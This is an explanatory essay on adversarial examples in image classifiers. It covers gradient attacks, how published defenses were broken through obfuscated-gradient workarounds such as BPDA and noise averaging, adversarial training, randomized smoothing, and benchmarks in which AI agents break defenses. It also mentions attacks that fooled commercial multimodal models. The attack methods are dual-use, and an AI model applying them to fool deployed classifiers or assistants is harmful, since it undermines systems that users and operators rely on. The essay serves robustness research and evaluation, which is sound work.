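# Broken defenses and inevitability theorems: what adversarial robustness shows about evidence of intractability

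## Adversarial examples and two kinds of evidence that a problem is intractable

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the best-studied case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, often with near-total confidence. Since 2013 researchers have tried to build image classifiers that resist such changes, but other researchers soon broke most of the proposed defenses. Theorists have also proved that, under certain assumptions, no classifier can resist them. The broken defenses and the proofs both seem to be evidence that the problem is intractable, but how strong that evidence is depends on how each came about and on what "intractable" means, which people rarely specify.

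### The cat and the guacamole

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives a picture as a row of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), assigns every label a probability, and returns the most probable label. Inception v3, a neural network from Google, assigns one of 1,000 labels to pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so each picture is a point in a space of 268,203 dimensions.

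In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed AI alignment researchers a photograph of a tabby cat, which a classifier labelled correctly with 88% confidence. Beside it was a copy that looked the same, which the classifier labelled "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* gives the few lines of code needed to make such a copy for Inception v3. The attacker starts with the cat image and computes a gradient, which measures how fast the log-probability of "guacamole" would rise if each of the image's 268,203 numbers went up a little. The attacker then moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the log-probability. If a number is now more than 2/255 from its starting value, the attacker moves it back to that limit, which is two levels on the usual brightness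 scale of 0 to 255. These steps are then repeated. Based on the losses that Athalye's code prints, the probability of "guacamole" was about 1.5% at step 10, 56% at step 20, 97% at step 30 and over 99% by step 100.

This attack uses the same procedure that trains neural networks. Training adjusts the network's weights by following the gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) with respect to those weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture instead, following the gradient with respect to the picture. Hence Carlini's rule of thumb: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model."

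Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered such pictures for deep networks. They found them for every network they studied and coined the term "adversarial examples". In the same year, Biggio and colleagues published a gradient attack that limited how far an input could be moved from the original, and used it to get malicious PDF files past detectors. Their paper is online as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the wider subject to attacks on simple spam filters in 2004.

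In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the total by εmn. This effect grows with n, which is very large for images, even though no single input changes by more than ε. They tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Setting ε to a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%, although a person could still read the digits easily.

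Random noise does far less harm, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues had already found this difference on handwritten digits. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 cut a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left half of them correctly classified. Applying the linear account to deep networks relied on the hypothesis that they behave almost linearly over short distances. That hypothesis led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The attack needs very little computation and fooled a wide variety of models.

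### What a defense has to achieve

A defense is any change to a model, its training or its inputs meant to stop attacks. Judging whether one works requires a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on a threat model in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because without one, a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of guacamole. In the usual threat model, the attacker wants the model to output any wrong label and knows everything about it, including its weights and the defense. Assuming this much knowledge follows an old rule of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

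The attacker's only restriction is the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed. The change is commonly measured by either ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value, or ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance given by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Most of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Each picture has 3,072 pixel values, so an attacker who changes all of them by the full 8/255 changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget on the same pictures is 0.5, so the ℓ2 test is milder.

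How well a defense does in a test then depends on whether the attack was designed for it. In labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), a slight rotation of the guacamole cat restored the correct label, so one could imagine a defense that rotates every picture before classifying it. But the next attack in Athalye's guide maximizes the average log-probability of "guacamole" over random rotations of up to 45 degrees either way, with a budget of 8/255, and the resulting cat is still classified as guacamole when rotated. Researchers call an attack designed against the defense being tested an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one to be of very little use.

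Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy strictly, as the share of test images for which no change within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images still labeled correctly. The published figure is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network in that paper had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for a budget of 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

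Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, δ the attacker's change and L the loss. In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted change that maximizes the loss for a given image and weights. In the outer part, the defender chooses the weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over images. Ordinary training has the same form without the "max". Weights that brought the whole expression close to zero would guarantee a small loss for every permitted change, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

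The formula also leads to adversarial training, in which the programmer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current weights and updates the weights on those examples. The attack is essentially the one that got the cat classified as guacamole, except that it pushes away from the correct label instead of towards a chosen wrong one. It tries to maximize the loss but may stop at a local maximum that is not the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that gradient attacks come near the worst case on those networks, though, as they concede, it cannot rule out an isolated higher maximum.

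### Three meanings of "intractable"

In the strongest sense, "intractable" means that no solution exists, because no architecture or weights can make the quantity in the formula small. Whether a solution exists always depends on the target. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked people to label CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered within the 8/255 budget. They estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of such images, so people score only about 90%. If that small study is right, 100% robust accuracy is out of reach simply because some of the labels no longer fit, which does not rule out a classifier that does as well as people do.

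A solution may also exist but be impractical to find or use. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out early on that a large enough network can represent practically any function, including a robust one, but that this doesn't guarantee training will find it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and estimated that the methods of the time would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match people on CIFAR-10, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. Extrapolating over so many orders of magnitude deserves some suspicion, and a better algorithm would change the estimate. A defense that ruins accuracy on clean inputs is also impractical for most uses.

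In the third case a solution may exist but nobody can verify it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Checking every possibility is infeasible. With a budget of 8/255, each pixel value can take up to 17 levels, so a single CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted variants, a number with 3,780 digits. Random testing hardly helps. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Searching with gradients is far more effective, but a search that finds no attack may have missed one. The alternative is a certified defense, which comes with a proof that no change within the budget alters a given prediction.

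A solution can be easier to build but harder to verify. Carlini said language models might be easier to defend than image models, because text gives an attacker fewer options, but worried more that nobody would be able to tell whether a defense worked. Carlini estimated that two days are enough to tell whether an image defense works.

### Two kinds of evidence

Track-record evidence that a problem is intractable comes from repeated failed attempts to solve it, such as the many broken defenses against adversarial examples. Structural evidence comes from a proof or argument about the problem itself. For adversarial examples, this consists mainly of theorems showing that they are unavoidable in high dimensions.

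A record of failure is most directly evidence about how much effort a solution would take, since it shows that the methods people tried, with the effort they put in, did not work. It can also be evidence about how hard a solution is to verify, if the people who failed had tested their work and believed they had succeeded. It is weak evidence about whether a solution exists, because we would expect repeated failures both if there were no solution and if there were one outside the methods tried.

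Structural evidence can in principle bear on all three meanings. A theorem may show that no classifier is robust, that robustness requires some minimum amount of data or computation, or that checking for it is computationally hard. But a theorem covers only problems that meet its assumptions, and someone still has to show that photographs meet them. Other structural arguments rest on measurements. Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class, and found that it extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for natural images of that class. Such a set passes close to every picture, which would explain why a small change to a picture of a cat can give it any other label. Because the measurement concerns networks that training has produced, it is evidence that a robust classifier is hard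 to find, but it leaves open whether one exists.

Adversarial robustness is a good case for testing both kinds of evidence, partly because failure is so clear. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that the image problem has an unambiguous goal, a simple limit on the attacker (such as 8/255) and accuracy as the score, all of which its successors for language models lack. They still call the image problem largely unsolved. The problem persists in newer systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques about a decade old to fool commercial models that handle both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

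The precise definition simplifies the problem, because real attackers do not limit themselves to changes of 8/255 per pixel value. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within this limit would not make a deployed system safe, but they argue that a model without it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Neglect does not explain the failures either. Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when its updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group there has continued the list with an automatic text classifier and had counted 2,806 further papers by 1 September 2026 (Waseda University, 2026). Many of these papers present attacks or applications, so the number of serious attempts at a defense is much smaller than the total.

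## How published defenses were broken

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) searched 612,495 preprints posted over ten years for defenses against adversarial examples. A simple text classifier narrowed these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. A language model then picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense, erring towards inclusion. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 211 that were certainly defenses, had public code and differed from one another in ways that matter to an attacker. They got 46 of these running. Most of the others needed outdated software libraries or lacked instructions, which is not evidence against the defenses themselves.

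Far fewer defenses have faced a determined attacker. The main evidence comes from three re-evaluations, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, in which researchers designed new attacks on published defenses. They examined 32 defenses and broke 30, one of them only partly.

### How a useless gradient passes for robustness

The standard attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, so it fails if that gradient gives no useful direction. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case, in which an ordinary network with no defense has its output scores rounded very finely, say to the sixth decimal place. Rounding hardly ever changes the predicted label, because the largest score is still the largest. But a rounded score stays constant until it jumps to the next step, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The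 attack therefore returns the original picture, and a researcher who counts the correct labels will report that robust accuracy is as high as clean accuracy.

But almost every picture that fooled the network before the rounding was added still fools it. The attacker only needs another way to find such pictures, for instance by changing the input slightly in many directions and recording how the scores change. An even simpler way is to remove the rounding, attack the remaining network, and give the resulting pictures to the rounded version.

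One of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had almost this flaw by accident. Its code passed the scores through the function log(exp(y)), which returns y unchanged in exact arithmetic. On a computer, this step made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing it was enough to break the defense.

"Gradient masking" was already the general term for a model's lack of useful gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defense's design makes unavoidable, whether or not the designer intended it. They found three causes and developed a way to overcome each.

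### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, a defense by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They aimed to disrupt the near-linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But as the pixel value rises, the digits flip abruptly and stay constant between flips, so an attack has no slope to follow. Buckman and colleagues knew this and wrote a special attack for such inputs. Against that attack, on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget, thermometer encoding had a robust accuracy of 50% alone and 80% with adversarial training.

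Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards exactly as designed, but when they computed the gradient they replaced the abrupt flips with smooth ramps. They call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding by itself and to 30% for the combination. The simplest version of BPDA works on any defense that cleans up a picture with some function g before passing it to a classifier f. Since the cleaned picture looks much like the original, g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can pretend that the derivative of g is 1:

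$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each step is then slightly off, but over many steps the attack still gets where it needs to go.

Defenses that use randomness produce stochastic gradients. Xie and colleagues defended a classifier by rescaling each picture to a random size and padding it with a border of random position. A gradient computed for one random draw can mislead an attacker about the next. Their strongest attack used a small set of fixed draws and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random draws at each step, the same method that kept the guacamole cat misclassified under rotation. Accuracy fell to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times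 out of ten.

Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defense runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model (one that estimates how probable a picture is) to rewrite each input as a similar but more probable picture. The gradient through the whole rewriting loop, like one through an extremely deep network, tends to shrink to nothing or grow without limit. Song and colleagues considered an attack through the whole loop impractical for this reason and because of the computation required, and they reported 46% accuracy at the standard budget. Athalye and colleagues again treated the rewriting step as if its derivative were 1, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

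### Three rounds of re-evaluation

Early attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had gone badly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten methods from the first seven papers on such detectors. One method, by Grosse and colleagues, retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about it. An attacker who did know chose a target digit and made it outscore both the other digits and the "adversarial" class. This attack succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, the increase was under 5%.

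Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their authors had believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple datasets. Detectors of this kind had learned to recognize what certain attacks produced, so they missed what an attacker with a different objective produced. That objective had to be designed carefully, because Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much more robust than it was. Even a defender who tried a tailored attack could easily have been falsely reassured.

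For the 2018 re-evaluation, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses whose authors argued that they withstood an attacker with full access to the model. All had been accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. The re-evaluation left out two defenses with certified guarantees and one whose authors claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The table gives the accuracy of each defense under the new attacks, within the budget its authors had chosen. Where authors had combined their method with adversarial training, the figure is for the method alone.

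| Defense | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Exploding or vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
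| Defense-GAN | Exploding or vanishing | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven breaks as complete and the one on Defense-GAN as partial. One of the six was on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input sits among its neighbors. "Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" had argued that the measure could identify adversarial examples and was hard to evade, but had not proposed it as a defense. Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest picture that a generative network can produce, on the theory that such pictures are safe. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures. A perfect version of the defense would leave those unchanged, so its accuracy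 would be 0%. The real version searches for the closest picture imprecisely and shifts the adversarial ones enough to spoil many of them. Athalye and colleagues then tried BPDA, which succeeded on 45%. Defense-GAN's remaining 55% accuracy is therefore due to its imprecise search.

Adversarial training and its cascade variant were as accurate under attack as their papers had reported, but the cascade variant's accuracy was only about 16%, at roughly half the standard perturbation budget.

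After these problems became known, more researchers tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated thirteen defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. They chose defenses that each illustrated a distinct idea, took only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, and reported on every defense they selected. All thirteen still fell well below their published figures, most of them to the level of a model without the defense. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

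Xiao and colleagues designed the k-Winners-Take-All defense to destroy the gradient. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs, the top 10% in the tested version, and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which outputs are largest, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at any point is valid only very close to that point. Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network with this defense and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They tested the defense with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest attack available without gradients.

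Tramèr and colleagues first ran the standard attack for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. When they plotted the loss around a few images, it looked like a series of plateaus with sudden drops between them, so they smoothed it. At each step they made 20,000 copies of the image with random noise added, computed the gradient for each copy, and moved in the average direction. After 100 such steps the accuracies were 0% and 0.16%.

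The second figure is far worse than adversarial training achieves on its own. Thermometer encoding also made adversarial training less effective, with 30% for the combination and about 50% for adversarial training alone. If the added defense weakens the attack that generates the training examples, the model trains on weak adversarial examples and has no protection against strong ones.

Another of the thirteen defenses, by Roth and colleagues, was a detector based on the observation that adversarial examples change label more readily than ordinary pictures when someone adds noise. This holds only for some attacks. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop just past the boundary between two labels, where noise easily changes the label back. Attacks that maximize the loss go far beyond the boundary and make the model unusually confident. The detector looked for either sign and reportedly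 caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a small change to a picture that would make the network's output scores match those for an ordinary picture of another class. The detector caught 17% of these attacks in its simpler version and 10% in one that required much more computation. When they also averaged over noise, detection fell to 0%, and the classifier was still wrong every time.

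### A defense undone by a minus sign

Anyone can check a paper's results for signs of a masked gradient without designing an attack. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access, although the second could always copy the first.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
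- A larger budget does not help the attacker.
- An attacker with no budget limit still fails on some images.

Diallo and Patras published a defense called Sabre in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. Its published results showed several of these signs. Sabre filters each picture before a network classifies it. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), Diallo and Patras reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%.

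On handwritten digits, they also reported over 60% accuracy against an attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, explains why this is impossible. Every pixel is within 0.5 of medium gray, so the attacker can turn every picture into the same gray square. With ten digits to choose from, a classifier given only gray squares is right about 10% of the time.

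Diallo and Patras replied that the point was theoretically sound but did not guarantee that any attack method would find such changes. But robust accuracy depends only on whether a harmful change exists, and the gray square is an example that can be found without a search.

Carlini broke four successive releases of Sabre's code. The evaluation of the first release applied BPDA to a filter that already had a usable derivative, which replaced a useful gradient with a poor one. Removing BPDA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, which Diallo and Patras acknowledged. They then added a step that rounds the pixel values. Their smoothed substitute for rounding had a bug that gave it a negative slope almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. The attack on this second release did need BPDA, and it succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, though against a model that Carlini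 had trained from the published code. The third release rounded to eight levels with no smoothing, so the gradient was exactly zero and robust accuracy appeared to be 90%. Carlini turned the rounding off to search for adversarial examples and back on to test them, and accuracy fell to 0%.

The fourth release had no rounding. Carlini seems to have used it for the demonstration in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The talk does not name the defense, but the conference and the details match. The classifier had 92% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. When Carlini ran the attack that came with the code, accuracy on the tested images went up to 100%. This is absurd, because leaving the pictures alone would then have been a better attack. At each step, the attack changes the picture according to

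$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

and then brings it back within the budget. Here L is the loss and α the step size. If moving in this direction makes the classifier more accurate, moving in the opposite direction might make it less so. Carlini put a minus sign in front of α, and accuracy fell to about 5%, or 4% in the written account. Random guessing would give 10%. Carlini did not establish why the gradients pointed backwards, and Diallo and Patras had not confirmed that the resulting pictures fooled the model. Even so, a reader who looked only at the first result would have concluded that the defense was perfect.

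The year before Sabre, reviewers for the same symposium had also accepted a flawed paper. It reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time with a budget of 2.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, even though a budget of 1 is enough to replace any picture with any other.

### The idea, the implementation or the evaluation

A defense can fail because its idea is wrong, its code does not implement the idea, or its authors tested it badly. The testing was inadequate in all 30 cases and in Sabre's, since a better attack overturned the authors' conclusion, but that doesn't mean the ideas were wrong too.

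The idea behind k-Winners-Take-All fairly clearly fails, because its whole purpose was to hide the gradient, and hiding the gradient does not remove adversarial examples. Roth and colleagues' detector also relied on a false assumption, that all adversarial examples share a trait of existing attacks. Carlini's attacks on Sabre, by contrast, provide little information about whether that kind of filtering could help slightly, because they did not depend on how the filter works and bugs explain at least the first three results. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they broke may well improve robustness, but nobody will know until those versions are tested properly.

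Most of these evaluations share one error. Researchers searched for adversarial examples, failed to find many, and concluded that few existed. The searches in 2017 ignored the detector. Those in 2018 mostly followed gradients that did not lead to adversarial examples, and by 2020 they took the defense into account but not well enough. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) was dismayed that the newer defenses failed in basically the same way as the old ones. Several papers argued at length that their defenses did more than make the gradient hard to follow, but Carlini judged that none of them did.

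The technical details vary more than this suggests. In seven of the thirteen cases from 2020, part of the remedy was to attack the whole defense, or something close to it, instead of leaving out awkward components. In five cases, the original attack maximized a loss that did not track success, so even a perfect search might have ended at an image the model classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses, but they needed no new techniques, and they conclude that the problem was how people tested the defenses. The 30 failures have too much in common to count as 30 independent trials of whether robustness is possible.

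Researchers kept publishing defenses with this error after 2018, although by then it had a name and a published list of symptoms. Carlini attributes this partly to the difficulty of designing good attacks and partly to a shortage of qualified reviewers. Each main machine learning conference was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers, so a few would always reach reviewers who could not spot the flaw. Incentives made the problem worse, because conferences rarely accept negative results, and someone who has spent six months building a defense therefore gains nothing by breaking it.

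### Handing the attacks to AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own, now looks too strong. In AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark for which Carlini and colleagues counted the defense papers, an AI agent gets the code of a defense and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within the budget. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half of its clean accuracy. The benchmark has 51 implementations from the 46 papers that the researchers got running, and 24 known defenses rewritten for a self-study course to be short and readable.

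The ICML version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the homework-style defenses but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the homework-style defenses and 30% of the real ones. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke nearly as many of the homework-style defenses (75%) but only 13% of the real ones. The real defenses seem to be harder largely because of their code. In an earlier version of the benchmark, an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 real defenses into a form that it could run on images, got 22 into a form with a gradient, and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it.

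The 63% of real defenses that survived therefore do not necessarily all work. A successful attack doesn't always fairly refute a defense either, since the researchers may have run some defenses with poor settings or in simplified form. The models could also have seen published breaks of some defenses in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much. The scores are from 2025 models, and current agents would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

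### What the re-evaluations left out

The three re-evaluations drew on 29 papers, less than 2% of the 1,652 that might propose a defense. Carlini had broken over 30 published defenses by 2024, and a dozen or so unpublished ones, which does not change the proportion much. The sample was also not random, so it does not show how often defenses fail. Tramèr and colleagues looked for distinct ideas, and their thirteen defenses therefore cover more approaches than thirteen variations on one idea would. Many of the other papers describe variants of adversarial training, the method that withstood re-evaluation in 2018.

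Publishing habits may also bias the record. As Carlini and colleagues note, researchers do not usually consider breaking one defense worth a paper, so attack papers tend to cover several defenses that share a new kind of failure. If an expert tried to break a defense and gave up, the attempt might go unrecorded. The 2018 and 2020 re-evaluations partly avoid this problem because their authors chose the defenses first and reported every result.

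Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, object to the re-evaluations' standard of success, which considers the model in isolation and gives the attacker its weights and unlimited attempts. A deployed model is part of a larger system, and an attacker must gain access to it and send it many strange queries, which the system's owner can notice and block. One of their examples is a published attack in which a hospital employee fools a model that checks about 82,000 requests for patient records per week and flags improper ones. They estimate that even an attacker with only partial knowledge would need to know about 30% of these requests, or nearly 25,000, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. The attacker would have to be someone with wider access, such as a member of the IT staff, who could bypass the model altogether.

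This is a good argument against treating each broken defense as a vulnerability in a deployed system, such as a hospital's. It does not make the classifiers more robust, and an attacker with full access is realistic for a model whose weights anyone can download. But it does point to defenses that protect the system around the model, which the record hardly covers. All 31 defenses against such attacks in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely available software library, either filter the model's inputs or change the model.

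Eykholt and colleagues also think that the broken defenses have made reviewers too suspicious, so that a new defense must be almost perfect to get published. Carlini made nearly the opposite complaint, that reviewers kept accepting defenses that did not work. The two complaints are partly compatible, since Carlini also wrote that conferences rejected good papers on defenses meant to resist only a more restricted attacker, and favored papers with impressive figures against every attacker, which were nearly always wrong. The 2018 and 2020 re-evaluations covered only accepted papers, so they would have missed most of those with narrower claims.

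## The defenses that held and how far they got

Two kinds of defense have held up on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training has kept nearly all of the robust accuracy its developers reported in 2017. Certified defenses come with a proof of robustness, so a new attack can overturn them only if the proof or the code contains a mistake. At the standard perturbation budget of 8/255, the best adversarially trained network withstands known attacks on 73.71% of test images, and the best certified networks are provably robust on about 40%.

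### Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the network and updating it. In the recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues used, the program moves each picture in a training batch to a random starting point within the budget, then takes ten steps of the usual gradient attack while the weights stay fixed. Each step changes a pixel value by 2/255, so ten steps are enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255. The program then computes the gradient of the loss on the altered pictures with respect to the weights and updates the weights once, as in ordinary training. It repeats the attack on the next batch using the new weights.

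Training against these attacks takes about nine times as much compute per update as ordinary training. An ordinary update takes about as much compute as running the network forwards three times. Each attack step takes about two forward runs, so ten steps take 20. The remaining work brings the total to 27. It includes computing the TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on the clean and altered pictures to balance accuracy on the two. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean pictures.

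Adversarial training survived re-evaluation largely because it adds nothing that hides the gradient. It produces an ordinary network with no rounding, filter or randomness, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly. Attacks also do less damage to such a network. When Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from many random points, it reached far lower losses on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. And they claimed only 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, published their code and invited others to break the defense. Today's standard attacks reduce their network's accuracy to 44.04%, about two points below the original claim, whereas most of the defenses in the three re-evaluations lost nearly all of their claimed robust accuracy.

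### A guarantee from a majority vote

Randomized smoothing gets its guarantee in a completely different way. It takes any classifier, shows it many copies of a picture with random noise added, and returns the label that gets the most votes. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the picture smaller than the following ℓ2 distance can alter the outcome of the vote:

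$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

To see where the formula comes from, think of the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the picture. If an attacker changes the picture by δ, the whole cloud shifts by δ. We know that a fraction p of the original cloud falls in the region that the classifier labels "cat", but we know nothing about the shape of that region. Cohen and colleagues showed that the shape that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with everything beyond it labeled as something else. This boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the center of the original cloud. The shift moves the center ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations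 closer to it, so in the worst case the share of votes for "cat" is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat". The certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, slightly more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker who uses that whole budget shifts the noisy copies by two standard deviations, and the classifier still labels at least 63% of them "cat".

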